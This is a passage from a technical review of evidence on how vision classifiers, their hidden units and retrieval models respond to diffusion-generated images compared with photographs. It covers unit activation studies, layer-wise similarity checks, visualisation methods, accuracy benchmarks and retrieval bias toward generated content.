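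However, the image-guided partners lowered activations more than the text-guided partners on SUN2012 and much less on ADE20K. If a trace left by the generator were the main cause, it is hard to see why keeping the photograph's layout would remove most of the effect on ADE20K. A difference in content explains the ADE20K result more easily, because the text-guided partners can show a different scene from the photograph.

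Image-guided FLUX.1 gave nearly the same result as moderate blur on SUN2012 (57.2% against 57.1%, with effect sizes of 0.211 and 0.205). The two comparisons used different networks and photographs, so the match could be a coincidence, but the smallest effects are still within the range that ordinary loss of quality can produce. A blur test on ADE20K would have settled whether the match is real, but Sen Sarma and colleagues report none. In the count of confirmed active units, the confidence interval for the image-guided FLUX.1 partners included zero (−0.01 to 0.38).

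The individual units suggest that the generated images differ from the photographs in their outdoor content. With text-guided Stable Diffusion images on ADE20K, the seven confirmed units with the largest drops were all for outdoor concepts, labeled "road, car", "crosswalk", "central reservation", "road", "mountain, bushes" and, twice, "skyscraper". The seven largest drops with FLUX.1 were also all in outdoor units. Strong units for indoor concepts barely changed. The "shower stall, cistern" unit, whose activation averages 5.26 on web pictures of its concept, fell by only 0.09 with Stable Diffusion, while the crosswalk unit, which averages 4.17, fell by 1.18.

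If the repeats used the same prompt, the word "interior" is a likely cause. A picture of a "street interior" may well have no road or crosswalk, which should make a crosswalk unit respond less. With image guidance, where the prompt doesn't contain the word, four of the seven largest drops for Stable Diffusion were in indoor units, and the largest drop was only 0.29.

This can't be the whole explanation, because on SUN2012 the text-guided images most reduced the responses of units for shower curtains and bidets, and none of the four snowy mountain units was among the seven units whose responses fell most. Streets may also be harder to draw from a list than bathrooms. Repeating the experiment without the word "interior" would show how much that word matters.

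In 2024, Dalal and colleagues noticed something similar in the crosswalk unit. Most of the Google images of crosswalks that failed to activate it were computer-generated, while the network had trained on photographs. But only about 11% of the crosswalk images failed to activate the unit, and at least one of those showed mostly sky, so this is weak evidence.

### Why class outputs and hidden units moved in opposite directions

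Kopf and colleagues used SDXL in their comparison of class outputs, and Sen Sarma and colleagues used it to generate the text-guided partners, so a trace in SDXL's images that always raised or always lowered activations could not produce both results. The studies differ in several other ways, some of which explain the contradiction better than others.

Hidden units and class outputs can move in opposite directions because a class output is a weighted sum of hidden activations, and some of the weights are negative. Suppose a "mug" output is twice the activation of a handle unit minus three times the activation of a bowl unit. If a photograph produces activations of 5 for the handle and 1 for the bowl, the output is 10 − 3 = 7. If a generated mug produces lower activations of 4.5 and 0.5, the output rises to 9 − 1.5 = 7.5. Recording the ten scene outputs for the matched pairs would show whether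 this happens, but Sen Sarma and colleagues report only the hidden layer.

The images also differ. Kopf and colleagues prompted for a close-up of a single object, which fills the frame and should strongly excite the matching output. When a prompt lists many objects, each one gets less space, and the generator may leave some out. In an example from *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (2024), a request for a cat on a chair next to a dog may produce a picture with the chair but no cat.

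Such failures are common. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, report that diffusion models get more than 80% of single-object tasks right but often less than 50% of tasks with several objects. In models they trained on simple artificial scenes with little data, crowded scenes reduced accuracy more than rare concepts did. In *ConceptMix*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked eight image generators for pictures of one object plus a varying number of extra concepts. The share of pictures with everything correct fell below 25% with three extra concepts and below 10% with four.

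These figures overstate the number of missing objects, because a picture also fails if a colour, count or position is wrong. They still make it likely that many text-guided partners lack an object on their list. If a bidet unit does not respond because the generator drew no bidet, the unit is working properly, and the result is not evidence against testing units with generated images. Running an object detector on the partners and keeping only those that contain the relevant object would remove this problem.

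Missing objects are a weaker explanation for the lower activations on the image-guided partners. These images keep most of the photograph's layout, yet on SUN2012 they lowered activations more than the text-guided partners did. Distortion explains that result better, although the generator may also have smeared small objects beyond recognition.

Pairing and thresholds explain only part of the disagreement. Regression to the mean inflated the 95.9% and the 1.000 in the scene study, but it didn't affect Kopf and colleagues' results, because they compared whole sets of images without first selecting strong responses to photographs. The concept comparison doesn't select strong responses either, yet it still shows a drop.

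The data therefore rule out selection alone and light compression or blur as explanations for the drop in hidden units. The reversal between SUN2012 and ADE20K also shows that the result depends heavily on how the partner is made. But the data can't show how much of the remaining drop comes from missing objects, stronger degradation or a response to generator traces. They also can't show whether the disagreement with Kopf and colleagues comes from the layer or from the pictures, because the two studies differ in both.

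### Hidden features in transformers

Both networks in the scene study are convolutional. For transformers, the closest comparison comes from Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They took 10,000 captioned photographs and generated an image from each caption with each of four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky). They passed all the images through the transformer DINOv2 and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations down into 32,000 features.

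For each feature k, they compared its average on the two kinds of image:

δ(k) = σ(mean on generated images − mean on photographs), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

δ is 0.5 when the averages are equal. In this analysis, a feature counts as suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Either requires a gap of at least 2.2. For all four generators, the tail of suppressed features was longer and denser than that of exaggerated ones. The skewness of the distributions ranged from −0.23 for Kandinsky to −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

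The negative skewness agrees in direction with the drop in the scene classifiers, but it describes the shape of the tails and doesn't mean that the typical feature responded less to generated images. These figures also don't give the number of features whose responses fell slightly.

Bohacek and colleagues interpret the gaps as failures of the generators. In their view, a feature for bird feeders is low because the generator produces too few bird feeders. They assume that DINOv2's features measure natural and generated images equally well. Researchers need to test that assumption before using generated images to describe units.

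Some of their evidence supports their reading. One suppressed feature responds to plain white areas on documents, and the generated documents visibly lack these areas even when they are specified in the caption. Features that are rare in photographs also had larger gaps, as expected if generators render uncommon things poorly. The gaps also depended on the generator. Those for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those for the closely related 2.1, but only at 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. If the features were responding to a trace common to all four generators, the gaps would have agreed more closely. A trace specific to each generator could still contribute, as could a smaller common one.

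Other studies of transformers compare whole layers. *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) plotted the features of a 24-layer CLIP model in two dimensions. Real and generated images overlapped almost completely in layers 1 to 5, separated best in the middle layers, and less clearly in layers 21 to 24. *Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) measured how similar CLIP's image features are to those of random text. Real and generated images differed on this measure in layers 1 to 12, but the difference shrank almost to zero in later layers.

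The two results conflict for the earliest layers, perhaps because they measure different things, but in both the difference peaks before the end of the network. If convolutional networks behave similarly, units in the middle of the scene classifiers could respond more differently to photographs and generated images than the 64 units in the last hidden layer did. Neither study measured individual units, so the size of any such difference is unknown.

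## Comparing the path an image takes through a network

A late unit can respond equally to a photographed mug and a generated one even if it responds to the handle in the first and the gloss in the second, as in the invented example of four scenes. This can happen in many ways in real networks, because a late unit usually computes a weighted sum of the activations below it. With 1,024 inputs, there are 1,023 independent ways to change them without changing the sum. Using generated images to explain how a unit works therefore requires comparing the earlier layers too.

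### A check based on photographs of the same class

Geirhos and colleagues designed a check for this and applied it to optimised images. To make such an image, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation of a chosen unit. They did this for the class outputs of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and then compared activations in each layer for three kinds of pair:

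- two photographs of the same class, whose average similarity, s_same, is the upper reference;
- two photographs of different classes, whose average similarity, s_different, is the lower reference;
- a photograph and an optimised image for the same class, whose average similarity is s.

The similarity measure is Spearman's correlation, which ranks a layer's values for each image and compares the two rankings. It is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Since even unrelated images share some active units, the score is rescaled:

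normalised score = (s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

The score is 1 when optimised images are as similar to photographs of the class as those photographs are to one another, and 0 when they are no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are.

The table shows invented activations for a layer of five units.

| Unit | Cat photograph 1 | Cat photograph 2 | Truck photograph | Optimised cat |
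|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 9 | 7 | 8 | 30 |
| Fur | 7 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Ears | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Wheels | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Fine grid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 |

For five units without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − Σd²/20, where d is the difference between a unit's ranks in the two images. The two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.8, so s_same = 0.8. The truck has correlations of 0.7 and 0.2 with them, so s_different = 0.45. The optimised cat has correlations of 0.4 and 0.5, so s is also 0.45, and the score is

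(0.45 − 0.45) / (0.8 − 0.45) = 0

The truck also has an average correlation of 0.45, largely because every image activates the edge unit, so a correlation of 0.45 is not evidence of partial agreement. If s were 0.66 in a later layer with the same references, the score there would be 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6.

Ranks don't reflect how large activations are, so the optimised cat's edge activation of 30 counts the same as the first photograph's 9. A set of images could therefore pass this check even if every activation were far too high. The check complements a comparison of activation strength but can't replace it.

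### What the check found for optimised images

Geirhos and colleagues used ten randomly chosen classes, ten optimised images per class and 138 layers and sub-layers. The largest layer has 802,816 values. Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so they compared only a sample of pairs.

Throughout the first two thirds of the network, optimised images were about as unlike photographs of their class as unrelated photographs were, but similarity rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. The late rise is weak evidence of a shared path, because the program optimised the images to excite the class output, and the last layers feed directly into that output.

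The scores for the earliest layers are harder to interpret. The correlation uses every position in a layer's maps, so it may be little higher for two photographs with cats in different places than for photographs of a cat and a truck. Calculating the score involves dividing by the gap between the two references, which is then small. With a gap of 0.02, an error of 0.01 in s changes the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues reduced the problem by excluding layers with a gap below 0.01 and smoothing the curve over neighbouring layers. They also accept that a useful image may differ from photographs in its low-level features. The failure in the middle layers is more serious, because units there respond to textures and parts of objects.

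These were optimised patterns, which look much less like photographs than samples from a diffusion model do. The study provides a test for diffusion-generated images and a reason to be cautious about relying on late activations, but it doesn't show whether diffusion-generated images would fail that test. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that people can build networks whose units behave differently on synthetic images than on photographs.

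One experiment suggests that photographs help people predict a channel's responses better than optimised images do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants images that excited a channel of Inception-V1 strongly and others that excited it weakly. These were either optimised images or photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would excite the channel more. They were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap was wider in a second experiment, at 72% against 91%.

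Geirhos and colleagues suggest the different paths as a possible explanation. But participants may instead have found the optimised patterns hard to read, or benefited from comparing photographs with photographs. The task was also easier than making most predictions about a unit, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range. Diffusion-generated images look more like photographs, so people would probably find them easier to read, even if the network processed them differently from photographs.

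### Visualisation methods that stay closer to photographs

Later methods try to keep synthetic images closer to natural ones, and *Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a version of the check. The program starts from a photograph x₀ and looks for an image x that maximises

f(x) − λ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖

where f is the target unit's activation, a is the set of activations in an earlier layer, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the photograph. With a moderate λ, the accentuated images correlated with photographs of the target class even more closely than those photographs correlated with one another, on average across layers. Without the penalty, the images drifted towards ordinary optimised patterns. A very strong penalty gave excellent agreement in early layers but poorer agreement in later ones.

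Part of this success is built in, because the program starts from a photograph and the penalty holds one layer close to it. A score above 1 also doesn't mean that an image is more natural than a photograph. Suppose that a photograph's activations are the class average plus independent variation, and that two photographs of the class have a Pearson correlation of r. An image that matched the class average exactly would then have a correlation with each photograph of

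√r

If r is 0.36, this is 0.6. The image agrees more closely with the photographs because it lacks their individual variation. Strongly guided diffusion images, which are less varied than photographs, might score above 1 for the same reason. A researcher should therefore treat a score well above 1 as a difference too. They should also look at each layer separately, since an average across layers can hide a failure in the middle of the network.

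*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) also uses photographs as a target. Its program adjusts an image until the values in each channel, in several layers at once, have nearly the same distribution as they do for reference photographs. This matching would partly guarantee a high score on the check, at least in the matched layers.

Their main evaluation uses other measures. ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of their images to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO, an earlier method. CLIP, which was not used in the optimisation, correctly classified 66.6% of the same images and 69.1% of real ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) ranks visualisation methods by how similar their outputs are to images of the class, by FID, and by whether other classifiers recognise the outputs. These are good tests of realism and content, but an image could pass all of them and still take an unusual path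 through the network.

In *VITAL*, Görgün and colleagues plotted the second-to-last layer's activations for five dog breeds. Images from another method, DeepInversion, fell within the right breeds' clusters, even though the researchers found it hard to recognise a dog in them. An image evidently doesn't have to look natural for its activations to agree near the output.

*VITAL* also has a technique that could improve the check, which compares every unit in a layer, including many that have no effect on the unit under study. In one of the paper's examples, a channel responds strongly to the background of a photograph but contributes almost nothing to a later unit that detects ears. Görgün and colleagues estimate each earlier unit's contribution by tracing the later unit's activation backwards through the weights, then multiply the earlier unit's activation by that contribution. Correlating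 these products instead of activations alone would compare only the path leading to the unit under study.

### Steering a diffusion model towards a unit

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) optimises generated images to activate a chosen unit, rather than relying on a prompt alone, and uses Stable Diffusion to keep them realistic. The method adjusts the starting noise and the numerical encoding of the prompt at each denoising step. With a sampler that adds no further randomness, these inputs determine the image, so the method can calculate how a small change in them would affect the unit's activation and make the changes that raise it.

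To choose a starting prompt, a vision-language model lists the objects in the five training photographs that most strongly activate the unit. Stable Diffusion then makes eight pictures of each object from a plain prompt, and the object whose pictures activate the unit most on average is used in the starting prompt.

For several units in the last hidden layer of an ImageNet classifier, the best word was "water". Plain pictures of water activated these units much less than the strongest training photographs did, but optimised pictures activated them more than those photographs. The optimised pictures also showed that the units responded most to different kinds of water. In a group of four of these units, each responded strongly to the pictures made for it but not to those made for the other three.

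A weak response to a plain prompt therefore doesn't show that the unit fails to respond to generated images. The plain and optimised pictures came from the same denoiser and decoder, so a trace common to all of the generator's output can't have prevented strong activations. The simpler explanation is that "water" was too broad a description. However, the optimisation could also have changed fine details in ways that raised the unit's activation, so traces may still have had some effect.

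The method can find only images that the generator can make. Augustin and colleagues note that it inherits Stable Diffusion's difficulty generating hands and feet, and that it could miss a concept the generator has not learned.

### Activations beyond the natural range

There are several reasons to be cautious about treating an activation as especially good evidence for a description just because it is higher than any training photograph produced.

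The program uses any change to the picture that raises the activation. If the strongest photograph of water gives an activation of 10 and an optimised picture gives 14, the extra 4 could come from a better view of water, an unusual combination of features or a texture that no camera would record. We can't tell which from the activation alone. A realistic generator limits which pictures the program can produce, but fine texture can still change a lot before a person notices.

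An activation outside the natural range can also have unusual effects in later layers, because training fitted their weights to the activations that photographs produce. Augustin and colleagues compared their method, *DiG-IN*, with an earlier one that changes pixels directly, using units that respond to the usual background of a class, such as sand for fiddler crabs. The earlier method reached higher activations, but its images showed mostly artificial patterns and usually lowered the network's confidence in the class. *DiG-IN* added natural-looking sand, and confidence rose. The images that activated the unit more strongly therefore showed less about its role in the network. The pixel changes must also have affected other units, so the high activation may not have caused the drop in confidence.

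Even if the image that excites a unit most is completely natural, it reveals little about the unit's other responses. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule based only on the images that excite a unit most and least, and their activations, can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint of the activation range, even for a piecewise linear unit. If the activations range from 0 to 10, guessing 5 for every new image is never wrong by more than 5. This is a worst-case result, and trained units may be much more regular. The participants who did better than chance with optimised images evidently learned something useful from them.

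An image can also exceed the range for a harmless reason. Many units average their response over the whole picture. If water produces a local response of 12 and fills half of a photograph, the average is 6, while a picture filled with the same water gives 12. Cropping photographs so that water fills the frame would test this explanation. A researcher could also stop the optimisation once the activation matches that of the strongest photographs, which makes the program less likely to add unnatural details that raise the activation.

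### Ordinary diffusion images, layer by layer

None of the studies here applies the full check to ordinary diffusion images made from prompts. The closest evidence comes from several detection studies, which found that the difference between photographs and generated images changes with network depth.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, measured how much blurring an image changes its features in each layer of CLIP:

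S(x) = cosine similarity of a(x) and a(blurred x)

where a(x) is the layer's summary of the image. Blurring changed the features of generated images more, and the gap was largest in an intermediate layer. Using layer 13 of 24, this one number separated the two kinds of image with an average AUC of 0.93 on GenImage. The same layer gave 0.89 on a second collection with images from 4,803 generators, so the result doesn't depend entirely on GenImage's mismatched file formats.

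This suggests that CLIP's middle layers rely more on fine detail for generated images than for photographs. But the evidence about the path is indirect, because Huang and colleagues compared each image with its own blurred copy, not with a photograph of the same subject.

The autoencoder test in *Déjà-VAE*, which needs no trained detector, also separated generated images from photographs best in DINOv3's middle layers and much less well in the last one. The author chose the layers using two of the test collections, and the choice did not fully carry over to a third, so the exact depth that works best probably depends on the images.

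Huang and colleagues offer an explanation. They estimated how many independent dimensions a set of images occupies in each layer of CLIP and DINOv2, and found that the number rises in the earlier layers and falls in the later ones. In their view, the later layers discard variation irrelevant to the model's task, which would include much of the difference between a photograph and a generated image. If classifiers behave in the same way, a class output could respond almost equally to both even if units in the middle of the network responded differently.

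The size of the difference in path remains unknown, because a detector can succeed when the paths are almost identical. In the earlier calculation for 1,024 independent features, a shift of 0.06 standard deviations in each was enough for an AUC of 0.92. If these shifts had random signs, adding them to an image's activations would multiply its correlation with another image by about

1 / √(1 + 0.06²) ≈ 0.998

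The check would miss a drop of 0.2%. The middle layers are therefore the best place to look for a different path, but high detection accuracy there doesn't show that one exists.

The check would be straightforward to run on diffusion images. A researcher could replace the optimised images with images generated from prompts for the same classes and keep both photographic references. Repeating the comparison with each channel averaged over positions would help, because generated objects tend to be larger and more central than photographed ones. The image-guided partners that Sen Sarma and colleagues made would need a stricter reference, because they keep the layout of the original photograph. They could easily correlate with it more than two ordinary photographs of the same scene type correlate with each other, even if the network processed their textures differently.

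To test whether the units on the path also have the same effect on the target for both kinds of image, the researcher could switch off an earlier unit and measure how much the target's activation falls for each kind. If it fell much further for one kind, the two responses would have different causes, even if the activations were equal beforehand.

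## Testing whole-model behaviour on generated images

Researchers can record a model's labels or search rankings without access to its internals, which they would need to compare activations layer by layer. The results are still relevant to how units respond, because a network computes its output from its units' activations.

Each layer takes its input from the layers before it, so if a photograph and a generated image produce different outputs, some units at every stage of the computation must respond differently to them. But units can also respond differently without changing the label. For example, a photographed mug might give 8 on a classifier's "mug" output and 5 on "teapot", while a generated mug gives 14 and 6. The classifier labels both images "mug", even though the mug output is nearly twice as high for the generated one.

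A changed output also has several possible causes. The network may be responding to a trace the generator left in the pixels, or the generator may have drawn a mug badly. Accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly, can't distinguish between these causes, so the interpretation of a change in accuracy depends heavily on how researchers made and chose the images.

### Prompts can raise or lower accuracy

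*Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (Stöckl, 2022) used definitions from WordNet as prompts. WordNet is a database of word meanings that also supplies ImageNet's categories. The prompt for dogs began "a member of the genus Canis" and never used the word "dog". A large transformer that correctly labels 88.6% of ImageNet photographs recognised an average of 4.16 out of ten generated images per class. It averaged 7.18 for buildings but 2.72 for animals, and it recognised none of the images for 162 of the 376 kinds of animal. Stable Diffusion may have drawn the wrong animal because it was given only a definition, so these failures are weak evidence about the transformer.

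Class names work better as prompts than definitions do. In *Diversity and Diffusion*, Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each class's WordNet names, such as "African chameleon, Chamaeleo chamaeleon". A ResNet-RS-152, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, scored 80.8% on photographs and 68.5% on the generated images. Some names were ambiguous. "Drake", for example, produced pictures of the musician instead of the duck that ImageNet uses the name for.

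They reviewed the 300 classes with the lowest accuracy and clarified 105 prompts, which raised overall accuracy by 3.7 percentage points to 72.2%. The images for the other 895 classes did not change, so accuracy in the 105 classes must have risen by about 3.7 / 0.105 = 35 percentage points. Prompt wording had caused nearly a third of the original accuracy gap between photographs and generated images. Some of the remaining gap came from the generator, which drew shapeless objects for "hammer" and screws and bolts for "nail".

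Guidance had a larger effect than the clarified names. Lowering it from 7.5 to 2.5 reduced accuracy from 72.2% to 59.2%. In another set, each image had its own prompt with random modifiers such as "partially occluded", "small" and "overexposed", and accuracy was 50.9%. The classifier and the generator were the same throughout. At a guidance of 7.5, the pictures are well lit, saturated and professionally composed, which makes the object easy to recognise. Weaker guidance and varied prompts produce less typical views, and sometimes depict the object less accurately.

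An accuracy figure for "generated images" therefore means little without the prompt and the guidance. Researchers who test units mostly use prompts that favour clear, typical views, such as the close-ups Kopf and colleagues chose.

### The same images, before and after fine-tuning

Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, tested several classifiers on the same 50,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the percentage each classifier labelled correctly.

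| Classifier | ImageNet photographs | Generated images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, trained on ImageNet | 79.3 | 55.9 | −23.4 |
| ViT-L/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 88.5 | 66.2 | −22.3 |
| CLIP-B/32, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81.3 | 64.1 | −17.2 |
| CLIP-B/32, without fine-tuning | 68.3 | 71.9 | +3.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on ImageNet and generated images | 80.4 | 89.0 | +8.6 |

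The prompts came from 80 templates, some of which were for sketches and other artistic renditions. This probably explains part of the drop for the first three classifiers, since networks trained on ImageNet photographs also do badly on sketches made by people.

The two CLIP models have the same architecture and received the same images, but CLIP without fine-tuning did slightly better on generated images than on photographs, while the fine-tuned copy did much worse. The performance gap between generated images and photographs therefore depends on the network's training as well as on the images.

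Bansal and Grover point out that Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder to interpret its prompts, so the generator and the classifier may associate a word with the same meaning. If the prompt "drake" produces a musician, CLIP may well match the picture to the word "drake", and this counts as correct. The other copy learns from fine-tuning on ImageNet that a drake is a duck, and it also learns the dataset's peculiarities. Marwood and colleagues found that ImageNet's "whiskey jug" class consists of clay jars with distinctive labels, and a generator won't necessarily draw only those. Fine-tuning might also make units more sensitive to fine texture, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the difference in meanings.

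The last row shows that one network can learn to classify both kinds of image without losing accuracy on photographs, but not that it uses the same units for both.

### Selection and ImageNet-D

Filtering the images can change the result even more than changing the prompt. Bansal and Grover removed every photograph and generated image whose CLIP similarity to a caption with its class name was below 0.3. The accuracy of the first ResNeXt-101 rose from 55.9% to 73.2% on generated images and from 79.3% to 90.8% on photographs. The gap shrank from 23.4 points to 17.6, so poor matches between image and label explain only part of it.

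*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did the opposite, selecting images to make a difficult test. The team used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate objects from 113 categories with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, typically with prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field" and "a knitted backpack". Before selection, the images were easy for CLIP ViT-L/14. Without fine-tuning, it scored 95.8% on images with varied backgrounds, 94.0% with varied textures and 93.8% with varied materials, against 74.6% on ImageNet.

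Despite that advantage, CLIP's units may respond differently to generated images than to photographs. The prompts name one main object, while an ImageNet photograph may contain several, and CLIP had also done well on Stable Diffusion images in the test by Bansal and Grover. A classifier trained only on ImageNet might have scored much lower on the same images.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only images that four models, including CLIP ViT-L/14, all got wrong. People checked that the remaining pictures showed the named object. This left 4,835 images, on which CLIP ViT-L/14 scores zero by design. The images were also hard for models not used in the selection. ResNet101 fell from 67.7% on ImageNet to 12.6%, and LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, fell from 89.1% to 72.0%.

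These drops would be evidence of a special problem with generated images only if selected photographs were easier. Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ImageNet:

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Selected photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

All three models did worse on the selected photographs than on the selected generated images, so selection can explain the low scores on ImageNet-D. Some of the photographs that fooled every model probably have wrong labels, whereas people had checked the generated images, so the comparison doesn't show that hard generated images are easier than hard photographs.

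### Retrieval models that prefer generated images

In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared photographs with generated images of the same scenes by testing retrieval models, which rank a collection of images by how well each fits a caption. These rankings are more sensitive than a classifier's label, which stays the same through most changes in the classifier's outputs, because even a small change in score can move one image ahead of another.

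The photographs came from Flickr30k and COCO, which have five captions per image. A language model merged the five captions into one description, and SDXL generated several images from it with different random seeds. Xu and colleagues kept the image whose CLIP features were most similar to the photograph's. This raised the average similarity from 0.53 to 0.65.

Five people then judged whether the photograph or the generated image was more relevant to the caption. On Flickr30k, they chose the photograph in 46% of cases and the generated image in 14%, and rated the two equal in 40%. The figures for COCO were almost the same. A model that agreed with them would usually rank the photograph higher.

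Xu and colleagues mixed photographs and generated images in one collection and searched it with each caption. The table shows how often the matching photograph and the matching generated image each came first on Flickr30k. The last two columns count only searches in which one of the two came first.

| Model | Photograph first | Generated image first | Generated share, Flickr30k | Generated share, COCO |
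|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 8.9% | 61.3% | 87% | 68% |
| NAAF | 21.9% | 27.8% | 56% | 50% |
| VSE | 26.4% | 32.0% | 55% | 53% |
| ALIGN | 35.8% | 41.6% | 54% | 53% |
| ViLT | 28.6% | 32.7% | 53% | 53% |
| BEiT-3 | 39.8% | 39.8% | 50% | 50% |

The preference for generated images was large in FLAVA, small in four other models and absent from BEiT-3's top results, although a slight preference appeared further down BEiT-3's ranking. Xu and colleagues measure the effect as the difference between the scores for real and generated images divided by the average of the two, so negative values indicate a preference for generated images. On Flickr30k, this ranges from −1% for BEiT-3 to −149% for FLAVA.

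If the difference in relevance score within a pair is normally distributed, a 54% share corresponds to an average advantage of about 0.1 standard deviations, and 87% to about 1.1. People who had a preference chose the photograph more than three times as often as the generated image, so an even split favours generated images more than the human judgements did. BEiT-3 may therefore give generated images a small advantage that happens to cancel their lower relevance.

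Most of these models encode the image and the caption separately, and then compute

score = t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + … + tₙrₙ

where t₁ to tₙ are the caption's features and r₁ to rₙ are the image's. For a fixed caption, this is a weighted sum of image features, just like a class output, so it fits the definition of a unit. A bonus for every generated image would inflate its scores in the same way as a synthetic shift in a class output.

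When Xu and colleagues searched only photographs or only generated images, three pretrained models did about equally well on both. They took this as evidence that the generated images were not more relevant to the captions. But this test couldn't have detected a constant bonus for generated images, because adding the same amount to every generated image's score wouldn't change their order. Such a bonus affects the results only when both kinds of image are ranked together.

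Some of the generated images' advantage may also come from a closer match to the caption. A picture made from a caption tends to show what the caption mentions and little else, while a photograph includes whatever was in front of the camera. A model might therefore score the generated image higher even where people judged the photograph more relevant. Choosing the generated image with a CLIP model could add to this effect if the retrieval models score images somewhat as CLIP does.

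### Evidence for a shared component

Xu and colleagues attribute the preference to extra information that generated images add to the model's features, and suggest that it is similar across images with different content. To find it, they trained a second version of VSE that was penalised whenever it scored a generated image above its matching photograph. They passed each generated image through both versions and subtracted one set of features from the other:

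p = r_corrected − r_original

In a two-dimensional plot, the image features were scattered but the values of p formed a cluster, so the correction was similar for pictures of very different things. Xu and colleagues then reversed the correction, adding −p to the features of photographs in the original model. This changed the relative difference on Flickr30k from −10%, in favour of generated images, to +18%, in favour of photographs.

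The result shows that a fairly uniform change in the features is enough to reverse the preference. It is weaker evidence that generated images contain that component. The penalty trained the second model to lower the scores of generated images, and moving them all in one direction is a simple way to do that. Reversing a change that lowers scores should raise them for photographs too. Calculating p for photographs would be a useful control. If photographs moved in the same direction, the cluster would reflect the retraining rather than the origin of the images.

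*Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* found that similarity to text helped separate generated images from photographs in CLIP, even when the text did not describe the image. A similarity bonus unrelated to content would produce this result, so the paper provides some separate support for one. But the generated images came from GenImage, whose mismatched file formats could have contributed to the separation.

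Even if SDXL images contain the component, images from some other generators may not, since the probes Willi and colleagues trained often failed on other datasets.

Training on generated images can strengthen the preference. Xu and colleagues replaced a growing share of VSE's training photographs with generated images, keeping the total the same. As the share grew, the model ranked generated images higher and got worse at finding photographs. With the penalty, however, training on both kinds almost removed the preference, and a stronger penalty reversed it. The effect therefore depends on how the network uses the generated images in training, as well as how many there are.

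*Generative Ghost* (2025) reports that video search models also rank generated videos higher, and that this preference grows with the share of generated videos in their training data. It attributes part of the effect to extra information from the generator. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), which examines how fine-tuning affects text search, describes the text, image and video results as a consistent pattern. These results make a general preference for generated content more plausible, but they don't show how large it is for image models newer than the six in the table.

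### Training on generated images and testing on photographs

A classifier can also be trained on generated images and tested on photographs, as in the texture and shape tests by Adamkiewicz and colleagues. Their main experiment used full images. With each of the thirteen generators, they made 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt and a low guidance scale of 2. They trained a ResNet-50 on each generator's images and tested it on real photographs and on new images from the same generator. The table shows the accuracy for some of the generators.

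| Source of training images | Year | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| SDXL Turbo | 2023 | 10.3 | 99.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9 | 94.6 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

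The classifiers trained on Flux-dev and Qwen-Image had learned to separate the classes in those generators' images, so a failure to train doesn't explain their poor results on photographs. Training on images from newer generators generally gave worse results, although Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium beat the older SDXL. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks to locate objects. Average precision on photographs was 20.2 after training on ImageNet, 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 with Qwen-Image.

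The two main causes they give are the poor fine texture that they found in their patch tests and that each generator's images cover too little of the variety in photographs. When the prompt is just a class name, newer generators tend to put the object in the centre, clearly visible, against a plain or blurred background.

They measured this variety with CLIP features and two scores. Each photograph has a neighbourhood, which contains the images most similar to it. Density counts how many generated images fall in these neighbourhoods. Coverage is the share of photographs with at least one generated image nearby:

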